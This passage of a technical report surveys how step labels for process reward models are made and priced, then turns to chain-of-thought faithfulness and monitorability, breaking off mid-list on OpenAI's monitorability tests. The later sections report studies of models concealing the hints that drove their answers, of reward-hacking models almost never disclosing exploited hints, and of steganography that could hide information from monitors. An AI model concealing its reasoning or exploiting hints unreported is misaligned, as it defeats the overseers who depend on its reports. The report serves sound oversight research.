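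Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, recorded how long twenty clinicians took to write rubrics for grading the notes that an AI system makes during medical appointments. To test a rubric, the researchers had a language model use it to score the notes that the clinician who wrote it considered best and worst. They accepted the rubric only if the best note scored higher in every run. The clinicians spent 919 hours in all, or 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, which is $29.50 at $100 an hour. The project used only 1,646 of the accepted rubrics, about half, so each rubric it used cost about $56. A typical rubric had five criteria. At the same pace per criterion, HealthBench's physicians would have needed about 2,900 hours, worth about $290,000, though this is a rough guess because the two projects' criteria differ.

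Legal rubrics cost more. In *LexRubric* (2026), three experts worked in turn on the rubric and reference answer for each legal question, and each expert earned between $44 and $74 per question. The 872 questions cost about $154,000, or $177 each. Such collections stay small because experts are expensive and scarce. *ProfBench* (2025), for instance, covers 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, and cites the difficulty of recruiting people such as physics PhDs with industry experience.

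Some of this work can be reused across tasks. For *FinProBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, researchers first wrote criteria for a whole occupation, then adapted them to each task. These shared criteria made up 60% to 70% of a task's rubric, which took about 35 minutes to write instead of four hours.

Shah and colleagues also had a language model write rubrics, for 2 cents each. They work for or with Canvas Medical, which makes the note-taking system and paid for the study. Their result is about how rubrics rank notes, and they caution that two rubrics can produce the same ranking while rewarding different things.

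### How often labellers agree

Spending more doesn't settle a label that competent people disagree about. People usually agree about whether an agent finished its task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged three computer-use agents, and pairs of students agreed on 89% to 99% of trajectories, depending on the agent.

Labelers agree far less about where a failure began. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science looked for the root cause of failures in long agent trajectories. Pairs of students chose the same step only 40.3% of the time and came within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, they were more than 20 steps apart. A PRM trained on one student's labels would often learn to penalize a part of the trajectory that another student considered harmless.

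Many projects report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance. If two people agree on a share p of cases and would agree on a share c by chance, kappa is (p − c) ÷ (1 − c), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), two annotators agreed 89% of the time about whether a coding agent had repeated a step. They would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance, so kappa was 0.77. Kappa was lower, at 0.64, for a less localized fault in which the agent keeps pushing useful material out of its limited working context.

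Preparation seems to help labellers agree. Kappa for the critical step was 0.73 in *CodeTracer* (2026), where the researchers labelled the trajectories themselves. Each researcher labelled every trajectory for a given task and could test doubtful cases using a reference solution and a working copy of the environment. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), kappa was 0.674 on long, code-heavy trajectories, lower than on a set of customer-service tasks.

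Annotators also disagree about steps in mathematics and science. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), researchers asked three people to find the first wrong step in solutions to logic and science problems. The researchers discarded about 15% of what they had collected, and only two of the three people agreed on 8% to 28% of the solutions they kept, depending on the subset. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and sometimes a fifth annotator until three agreed, and discarded the solutions on which three never did. Discarding disputed solutions makes a dataset cleaner, but it also removes many of the cases where a grader most needs guidance.

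Labels can also be poor even when reviewers agree with them. Deshpande and colleagues' reviewers changed the labels on only 5% to 6% of operations in a sample of the agent trajectories, but reviewers may accept an existing label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later found that annotators had placed related errors inconsistently, sometimes on the model's message and sometimes on the tool call. Some categories overlapped, such as "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance", and some annotators' explanations contradicted the text they had marked.

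Writing a criterion down narrows the question, but experts still disagree about whether an answer meets it. For *PRBench* (2025), a set of finance and law tasks, reviewers accepted 93.9% of the criteria that other experts had written. But *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, and finds disagreement in 22.5% of them. The rate was 30% for criteria about whether the model should have asked for more context.

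Agreement may fall further as models improve. Shah and colleagues compared how pairs of clinicians' rubrics ranked ten notes on the same case, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The median was between 0.47 and 0.57 for four early versions of the system, and between 0.38 and 0.43 for three later versions, which wrote better notes. The researchers think agreement fell because nearly all the notes were good, which left only small differences to rank.

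### When the model is better than its graders

People can only mark errors they recognise. If a model reasons better than its labellers, they will pass some subtle mistakes and reject some sound steps that they can't follow. A PRM trained on their labels learns the same errors, and a policy trained against that PRM gets reward for steps that look right to the labellers. Taking a majority vote among more labellers removes random slips, but not mistakes that they all make.

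Pandit and colleagues' study of olympiad solutions suggests that the time needed to label steps becomes a problem before people's ability to label them does. Their annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees in mathematics, marked 780 of 1,860 steps by leading models of 2025 as incorrect. The annotators could still grade this work, but it took them 16 minutes per step. However, they had official solutions to help them, which new research problems don't have.

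A computer can check the steps of a formal proof, so no person has to grade them. At 20 seconds per line, one person would need about 47 years of full-time work to read a proof of 17 million lines. People still have to confirm that the formal statement at the top is the theorem they wanted and not an easier one, but that takes much less work.

Labels from people also make it hard to tell whether a grader is better than the people who wrote them. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, scored 0.698 out of 1 at predicting physicians' verdicts on the HealthBench criteria, while physicians scored 0.672 at predicting one another's. The model therefore predicts physicians' verdicts at least as well as a typical physician does. We can't tell from this test whether it is a better judge of medicine, because a grader that was right where the physicians were wrong would lose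 points.

One reply to the ceiling argument is that someone who would never have found an error may still be able to confirm it once an AI system points it out. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes labeling more than 63,000 steps by coding agents entirely by hand as too expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 instead drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people then read each failed trajectory, checked the evidence and made the final decision. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, though some of it may come from both people starting with the same draft.

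Another way to use AI help is to have people concentrate on the doubtful cases. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, two language models label every step first. People then spot-check the solutions on which the models agree and fully label those with minor disagreements. In the spot checks, two people agreed more than 95% of the time on where the errors were. The weakness is that if both models miss an error, a person will see it only if it is in the spot-checked sample.

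AI help has saved less time than one might expect, because people still have to read the work. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators who reviewed errors flagged by an LLM judge took about 20 minutes per customer-service trajectory and 30 minutes per data-analysis trajectory. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators took 30 to 40 minutes without such help, though on different tasks. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of industrial agents, needed only 8 to 12 minutes. They agreed with the judge's assessment about 60% to 65% of the time, so they were not simply approving it, and skipping their review would have left many disputed labels in place.

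People can also write general hints instead of labelling individual steps. For *Memento No More* (2025), experts read failed agent trajectories, identified a recurring type of mistake and wrote a hint about how to avoid it. A language model then found other steps with the same mistake, and the experts checked a sample. Writing 24 hints for one set of office tasks took 7.6 hours, or about 19 minutes per hint. Deshpande and colleagues could have labelled and verified about four trajectories in that time.

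This approach works only as far as experts can put their intentions into words. When Shah and colleagues asked their clinicians which judgements had been hardest to turn into criteria, the clinicians named the patient's emotions, who had said what, and treatment plans that came up during the appointment. A doctor may well notice that a note has missed a patient's distress, but a grader with only the written criteria will not mark the note down for it unless someone has found a way to write that criterion.

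## What machine-made step labels cost and get wrong

Developers can avoid paying human labellers by having a machine label the steps. The best-known method, from the 2024 project Math-Shepherd, needs only the correct final answer to each problem.

### Labels from rollouts

Math-Shepherd judges a step by what happens after it. A model takes the solution up to that step and finishes it several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Each continuation is a rollout. Researchers call the result a Monte Carlo label, after the general technique of estimating a quantity by random sampling. If c of T rollouts reach the right answer, the developer can choose between two labels:

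soft label = c ÷ T

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

The answer to the class-average problem from the start of the report is 84. If seven of eight rollouts from the correct first line reach 84, that line gets a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1. If none of the eight rollouts from the faulty second line reaches 84, both of its labels are 0. The soft label estimates how likely the model doing the rollouts is to reach the correct answer from that partial solution.

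The method replaces labellers' time with computation. As Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Athena*, a solution with K steps needs T × K rollouts, where T is the number per step, whereas an outcome label needs none. With eight rollouts for each of ten steps, the model writes 80 continuations to label one solution. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so the extra text is equal in length to about 36 full solutions.

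This method costs much more for agents. For the 100,000 trajectories of 100 steps priced in the previous section, eight rollouts per step would require 80 million partial runs. That would be cheaper than the $16.7 million for specialists only if each run cost less than about 21 cents. Before each run, the developer would also have to restore the agent's files, web pages and accounts to their state at the step where the run begins.

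### Wrong steps that pass and sound steps that fail

Suppose a solution contains a wrong step, and the model notices and repairs it in 10% of rollouts. The chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, so the hard rule passes the wrong step about 57% of the time. Extra rollouts make this worse, because each one is another chance of a lucky recovery. The table gives the chance that the hard rule passes a step:

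| Share of rollouts that succeed | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 48 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 62% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99% |
| 30% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

Soft labels avoid this problem but can score a sound step as low as a wrong one. On a very hard problem, the model may finish correctly only 10% of the time even when every step so far is sound. The sound step then gets the same label, about 0.1, as the wrong step that the model repairs 10% of the time, and running more rollouts only makes that estimate more precise.

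Wang and colleagues give an example of a strong model repairing a false step. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution contains the false claim that 133 is 13 × 10. A weak model continued from there to the wrong answer, 529/4. A strong model found that the claim would not give whole numbers, went back to the true factors, 19 and 7, and reached the correct answer, 205. The false claim would therefore tend to be labelled bad with the weak model's completions and good with the strong model's.

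A better model is therefore not necessarily a better labeller. It completes more of the sound solutions, but it also corrects more of the unsound ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares hard labels from seven Qwen models with the human labels in PRM800K. The models' labels matched the human ones on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. A general model with 32 billion parameters scored 63.1%, slightly below the 65.5% of a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

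One remedy is to compare the model's chance of solving the problem after a step with its chance at the start. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, divide the estimated success rate after the step by the success rate from the problem alone, and pass the step if the ratio is above 0.5. If a wrong step reduces the success rate from 80% to 10%, the ratio is 0.125 and the step fails. A sound step on a hard problem, where the rate is 10% both before and after, has a ratio of 1 and passes. The rule works only if the model solves each problem at least occasionally. It also depends on some human labels, since Sun and colleagues chose the threshold after examining 1,000 steps that people had already marked.

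### Cleaning the labels afterwards

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* proposes a two-stage method for correcting noisy Monte Carlo labels. In the first stage, a language model reads the successful rollouts and counts a rollout as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step. For rollouts by a general 7-billion-parameter model, this raised label accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%, or to 71.0% when a larger model read them.

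The second stage deals mainly with sound steps that got bad labels. The researchers train a PRM on the corrected labels and have it score the same steps. The score replaces the label wherever the two differ by more than a threshold. They then retrain the PRM and repeat the process, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

They tested how well the resulting PRMs found first errors on ProcessBench and chose among eight solutions on four mathematics tests. The table adds a PRM from another team and two ways of answering without a PRM:

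| Method | ProcessBench score | Accuracy on the mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| The same, with self-corrected successes removed | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| The same, with relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on filtered labels | 73.5 | 76.1% |
| No PRM, one answer per problem | n/a | 72.7% |
| No PRM, majority vote of eight | n/a | 75.8% |

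Cleaning the labels nearly doubled the PRM's ProcessBench score. In one solution, a step treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels scored that step at 88.9 out of 100, and the final version scored it at 35.8.

The results for choosing answers are weaker. Using the PRM trained on a million raw step labels was less accurate than taking a single answer from the model. The PRM trained on the cleaned labels only matched a majority vote, which needs no labels.

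The method assumes that when the PRM's prediction strongly conflicts with a label, the label is usually wrong. If the PRM has learned a consistent mistake, relabelling will add that mistake to the training data. The first stage also catches only explicit corrections, so a rollout that uses the right number without stating the correction still counts in favour of the wrong step.

### Keeping only the labels that two sources agree on

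Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on labels from a stricter process called consensus filtering. Zhenru Zhang, Chujie Zheng and colleagues describe it in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They start with Monte Carlo labels, have a strong language model judge the same solutions, and keep only the examples on which the two agree. Lucky rollouts and the judge's mistakes tend to affect different steps, so a label supported by both methods is more reliable than a label from either alone.

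The score of 73.5 can't be attributed to filtering alone, because the PRM trained on 1.5 million samples, about twelve times as many as the PRMs in the rows above it. Filtering also assumes that the judge can catch mistakes the rollouts miss. If both accept the same wrong step, it stays in the data and looks more trustworthy after filtering.

Wang and colleagues apply the same principle to two rollout models, one weak and one strong, and keep a label only if both produce it. On solutions to 50 problems from PRM800K, the weak model's labels were 78.2% accurate and the strong model's 83.4%, but the labels on which they agreed were 94.1% accurate. These figures cannot be compared with the 61.0% to 66.5% above, because accuracy depends on how many of the sampled steps are sound.

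Wang and colleagues then trained a PRM on about 5,000 filtered samples, compared with about 300,000 for the ordinary method. Creating the data took only 1/45 of the computing time. Each label takes more computing time this way because two models have to do rollouts, but the method needs far fewer labels. However, the filter removes steps that the two models label differently, which happens most often in hard cases, such as when only the strong model can build on a sound step.

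### Doing fewer rollouts

Developers can save computation by looking only for the first error. In a ten-step solution with a wrong final answer, they run rollouts after step 5. If enough succeed, they assume the first five steps are sound and search the last five. Otherwise, they search the first five. Halving the range each time finds the error in at most four tests.

Sun and colleagues measured the saving on 800 wrong solutions. Their adaptive version starts the search at an earlier step on hard problems, where models tend to go wrong sooner. It also stops running rollouts once ten have succeeded, whereas the other two methods always run 48.

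| Search | Steps tested | Text generated (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| One step after another | 4,204 | 76.7 million |
| Binary search | 2,620 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive binary search | 2,539 | 27.3 million |

The adaptive search generated 64.39% less text than testing steps in order, while plain binary search generated 44.54% less. Nearly all the extra saving comes from varying the number of rollouts, since the better starting point saved only 81 tests. Sun and colleagues labelled 50,000 steps this way in about 260 hours on four A100 graphics processors. If an hour on one processor costs $2, each label costs about 4 cents, compared with the 17 cents estimated earlier for a human label in PRM800K.

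Binary search assumes that every partial solution before the first error will pass the test and every one after it will fail. A single wrong result can therefore spoil several labels. Suppose the first error is at step 3, but the test after step 5 passes because of a lucky recovery. The search then moves on to steps 6 to 10, and steps 3, 4 and 5 go into the training data as correct.

Rollouts may not be necessary at all. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, label a step by how it changes the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, compared with some plausible wrong ones. For a problem q, a step s, the correct answer A and M wrong answers Ã, the label is

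[log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − (1/M) Σ [log p(Ã | q, s) − log p(Ã | q)].

If a step in the class-average problem raises the probability of 84 from 0.10 to 0.40, the first bracket is +1.39. If it also lowers the probability of each wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.02, the average of the other brackets is −0.92, and the label is the difference, about 2.3. The model only computes the probability of each answer, which is much faster than writing out solutions.

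This method took 84% less time and generated 98% less text than eight rollouts per step by the same model. A PRM trained on the labels scored 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for one trained on Monte Carlo labels. When Lee and colleagues left out the wrong answers and used only the change for the correct answer, the PRM ranked a correct step above an incorrect one just 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

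The method still needs the correct answer to each problem. Its labels are also noisy on early steps, when the model can predict little about where the solution is heading. Using rollouts for the first step alone raised the ProcessBench score to 36.8 but reduced the time saved to 70%. Like a soft label, the method's score measures progress towards the answer, not validity, so an unsupported but correct guess could score well. Lee and colleagues tested the PRM only on finding errors and choosing solutions, not in reinforcement learning.

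### Language models as step judges

A developer can also ask a language model whether each step is correct, which doesn't require a known answer. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) reports that checking 1,000 steps with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, cost about 30 cents, and puts the price of expert labels for the same number of steps at $500.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade 594,690 steps from PRM800K and compared its verdicts with the human labels. They count a step as sound only if a person marked it positive, so a neutral step, which is correct but makes no progress, counts as unsound. They measure bias as the share of steps the model passed minus the share people marked positive.

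| Steps | People passed | GPT-5-mini passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 characters | 90.4% | 80.3% |
| 50 to 100 characters | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| 100 to 200 characters | 91.3% | 83.7% |
| 200 to 500 characters | 92.1% | 62.2% |
| In the first fifth of the solution | 89.7% | 92.4% |
| In the last fifth of the solution | 92.1% | 59.9% |

GPT-5-mini was too strict almost everywhere, but the size of the error varied widely. It was too strict by 7 to 10 points on steps of up to 200 characters and by about 30 points on longer ones. It was slightly too lenient at the start of a solution and became steadily stricter, ending 32 points too strict. The error was largest, at nearly 44 points, on steps near the end that restate earlier work, such as a line giving the final answer.

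Only 3% of the steps are longer than 200 characters, and long steps tend to come late, so the two patterns partly overlap. The definition of "sound" does not explain the strictness. If neutral steps counted as sound, people would have passed at least as many steps, so the gap would be no smaller.

A PRM trained on these verdicts would learn to give long and late steps lower scores, whether or not they are correct. As with human labellers, a majority vote would not remove a bias that all the verdicts share.

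Murugaboopathy and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about its strictness and had it grade again. On 1,000 test steps, the overall gap fell from 7.8 points to 0.9, and accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. But passing every step would have been 91.6% accurate. On a smaller sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, where guessing would get 50%, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. The feedback made the judge more lenient without making it better at telling good steps from bad. The definition matters here because a judge looking only for errors has no reason to reject a neutral step.

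Random errors are easier to reduce. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found in *ScalePRM* that a majority vote over 16 checks of each step matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Showing the judge the correct final answer worked less well than voting. The judge tended to pass flawed steps in solutions that reached the right answer and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't.

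### PRMs trained without labels or answers

Gadetsky and colleagues train their PRM on a language model's own probabilities. They place a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and read off the probability the model assigns to that sign. Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.2 after step 2 and 0.6 after step 3. The score for "the first error is at step 2" is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.72. The score for "there is no error" is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.11.

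One method has a language model score about 13 solutions together in one prompt, each with its proposed step labels, so that earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. A process reward model (PRM) learns to propose error positions that give the whole batch a high score. On the four parts of ProcessBench, it averaged about 48, compared with 37 for the same language model judging one solution at a time. Training took 5.5 hours on eight processors, only slightly longer than training on human labels.

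The method relies on the language model already being able to recognise errors, and the training does not correct mistakes the model makes consistently. The batch score was also sometimes highest when every solution had the same verdict, such as an error in the first step, regardless of what the solutions contained. Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a penalty for this.

### Proof checkers

Formal proof checkers are the only labellers here that make no such mistakes. A program such as Lean accepts a line of a proof only if it follows from earlier lines under fixed logical rules. It needs no rollouts, and its result doesn't depend on which model wrote the proof or how long the line is. For proofs written in a formal language like Lean's, a developer has no reason to pay for any other kind of validity label.

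Most reasoning is not in that form, and the class-average problem illustrates why. A checker could reject the second line of the solution, because its two sides come to 2,520 and 2,500, and accept the sum in the third line, which is correct as arithmetic. But the first line turns a sentence about students and their scores into a formula, and the checker can't verify that the formula matches the sentence. A person or a model has to make that translation, and if it contains a mistake, the checker's labels will be exact but will apply to the wrong problem.

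Outside mathematics and programming, reasoning steps often can't be translated into a formal language. For example, no set of rules determines which website an agent should search next or whether a doctor should order another test.

### How far machine labels can replace human ones

The source of the labels seems to matter little when PRMs rank finished solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten PRMs choose among eight solutions to each problem in three mathematics tests. Some were trained on human labels, some on Monte Carlo labels and one on no labels. Their average accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%, while a perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%. Two of the PRMs had the same base model and training solutions, and the one trained without human labels scored 60.1%, against 60.0% for the one trained with them. Scores this close are weak evidence about which labels are better.

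Finding the first error, which ProcessBench measures, is a more demanding test. Sun and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on three sets of labels. It scored 41.1 on ProcessBench with PRM800K's human labels, 35.5 with the team's own 50,000 machine labels and 26.6 with Math-Shepherd's. However, PRM800K has sixteen times as many labels as the team's set.

Consensus filtering reverses that order. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 73.5, while a PRM built on the same base model with PRM800K's human labels scores 56.5, though some of that lead may come from more data. Given this result and the higher score of Fan and colleagues' outcome-trained grader, there is little reason to buy human step labels in bulk for mathematics.

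Human labels are still needed to check machine-made ones, and the accuracy figures for Monte Carlo labels, judges and PRMs all come from such comparisons. A small sample may be enough, though. Murugaboopathy and colleagues used 1,000 expert labels to fit a statistical model that predicts an expert's verdict from GPT-5-mini's rating and the step's type, length and position. Picking the solution with the best average prediction gave the right answer 13.7 percentage points more often than using the raw ratings, and about as often as using expert labels for every step. This works well for ranking existing solutions, but a policy trained on such a score could raise it just by changing the length of its steps.

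Outside mathematics, many tasks have no known answer to compare with, and the evidence is much weaker. In one test by Murugaboopathy and colleagues, GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected 89% of the actions in a set of web-browsing tasks. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong actions, it was right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. A larger model might do better, but a developer would need human labels to find out.

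## Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer

A step label is a judgement on text, whether it comes from a person, a rollout or another model. But the model's answer comes from computation inside its network, which the text may not describe accurately. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects that computation.

The class-average problem shows how faithfulness differs from correctness. The model that answered 83.33 made a mistake in its second line and carried the wrong total through to the end. If it computed the answer that way, its reasoning was faithful but incorrect. Another model might have memorized the answer, 84, in training and then written out a correct calculation it never used. That reasoning would be unfaithful, but a grader who saw only the text would pass it.

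People also confuse faithfulness with plausibility, readability and monitorability. Reasoning is plausible if it convinces a reader, as the unused calculation would. It is readable if a person can follow the language. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose scoring readability from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), whether or not the reasoning is correct or faithful. Reasoning is monitorable if a reader, usually another model called a monitor, can use it to predict facts about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because one sentence about tampering with a test can reveal cheating even if the rest of the chain of thought describes little of what the network did.

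Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, counted how often correctness and faithfulness come apart. Two experts judged more than 1,000 chains of thought, which four models had written for questions on logic, general facts, mathematics and biology:

| Final answer | Reasoning judged faithful | Reasoning judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 |

The experts found unfaithful reasoning behind 23% of the correct answers and faithful reasoning behind 48% of the wrong ones, so an outcome label is a poor guide to faithfulness.

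### Two ways for text and answer to come apart

Shen and colleagues describe two forms of unfaithful reasoning. In post-hoc reasoning, the model settles on an answer first and then writes steps to justify it, like the model that remembered 84. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. A model might discuss the highest scores in the class and then give 84 without using them. The experts classified 42% of the unfaithful chains as post-hoc reasoning and 58% as spurious.

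The experts could not observe the models' computation, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness. The most common, at 24%, was a skipped step. But a model may skip a step because it got the result some other way or because the step was too obvious to write down. Careful post-hoc reasoning may leave no visible sign. The two experts' final labels agreed closely, with kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, but only after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle.

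Davies and Bearman add two failures that are harder to detect. Writing can help a model even when the words don't describe how it reached its answer, because the network does more computation with each word it produces. A model could also hide information in its choice and order of ordinary words, which is called steganography. No single test detects all of these failures, so researchers use several.

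### Planting a hint

Hint tests look for post-hoc reasoning. A researcher asks a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it:

faithfulness rate = switched answers where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biases to prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured, and found that models followed the biases without mentioning them. Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these.

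Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out such a hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting hints to save space. When a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, Chen and colleagues found that it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

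Young ran a larger version with 12 open-weight models from nine families, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 MMLU and GPQA questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. One hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, which gave the models no text to mention, so Young left it out of the main analysis. The other five produced 10,276 switched answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning presented the hint as a basis for the answer:

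| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Reasoning credited the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

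The models disclosed social pressure least often and rule-breaking most often. Young suggests that safety training may encourage them to discuss ethical violations openly.

The overall rate was 69.7%, but individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

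DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young used more explicit hints and different judging criteria, and the company serving the model may have updated it. Neither number measures how often DeepSeek-R1 reasons faithfully in general.

The results also depend on whether the researcher reads the chain of thought or the final answer. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. A grader who sees only the final answer would miss most of these references.

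A hint test covers only the influence that the researcher planted. If a model mentions the professor, the rest of its reasoning may still be invented. If it changes its answer without mentioning the professor, the hint may have had no effect, because models sometimes change their answers by chance. Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

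Zaman and Srivastava, whom Young cites, also question the requirement to name the hint, and argue that a chain can be faithful without doing so. For example, a hint might lead a model to a real argument for the hinted answer, and the model might then write down that argument and use it. The chain would omit where the idea came from but correctly describe the reasoning that followed.

### Editing the text

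Researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and reworded steps. They found that the models' reliance on the written reasoning varied greatly between tasks.

Suppose a model working on the class-average problem has correctly written that the scores add up to 2,520. A researcher changes this to 2,400 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 80, it is using the written total, but if it still answers 84, it is getting the answer some other way.

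Cutting a chain short shows whether the model could already have answered at that point. Boppana and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and called the extra text "performative". Rewording a chain without changing its meaning tests for steganography. If the model then does worse, the exact words were carrying information that a reader would not see.

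These tests are hard to interpret when an edit doesn't change the model's answer. The model may not have used the text, or it may have used the text closely enough that it detected the false total and corrected it, as models often do in rollouts.

Even when the answer changes to match the edit, the test shows only that the text affected the answer. The model may rely on its written total of 2,520 without having got that total from the multiplication beside it, and editing the total would not reveal this.

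### Looking inside the network

Two other methods work on the network itself. In one, Martin Tutek and colleagues (2025) train a model to forget the content of one reasoning step, then ask the question again. If the answer changes, the model was probably relying on that knowledge, even if it would have ignored an edit to the written step. But it is hard to remove one fact without damaging related knowledge, and the answer may change because of that damage. A model can also depend on a fact without using it in the way its text describes.

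The other method traces the computation directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic followed the internal signals of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

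The explanation is correct arithmetic, so a grader would have no reason to mark any step wrong, but it doesn't describe what the network did. The model had learned to explain addition from human writing about arithmetic, separately from learning to add.

Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped to produce it, and this case does not show that chains of thought in general are unfaithful. A model that writes "carry the 1" before it answers may then use that line. Tracing is slow and incomplete. Anthropic reported in 2025 that tracing captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needed hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

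### Whether hard tasks make the model use its text

The best objection to the hint experiments is that they use questions the model can answer without writing anything. A strong model can answer many MMLU questions from memory, and copying a professor's answer takes no working. But the network can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so on a hard enough problem, such as a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The answer then depends on the text, and a model that left out the real reasoning would probably fail the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

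*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests part of this argument by altering models' chains of thought and having the models continue from the altered text. On easy tasks, the models still reached the right answer despite the changes. On hard tasks, they followed the written chain even when it was wrong. The effect varied sevenfold between MMLU subjects, although the questions all had the same format. Across 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation explained by the paper's statistical model, and the type of alteration for 0.8%.

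Difficulty depends on the model, and its effect was steeper for the weaker model in the study. Extra training in reasoning partly offset the effect in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

These results support the claim that models use their written reasoning on hard tasks. They don't establish that the text describes the computation behind it, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* explicitly leaves that question open. A model may also follow a false step on a hard problem because it can't tell that the step is false.

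### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

For safety, it may be enough that a monitor can predict what a model did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of this, covering 24 environments. They are of three kinds:

- In intervention tests, researchers change something in the model's task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
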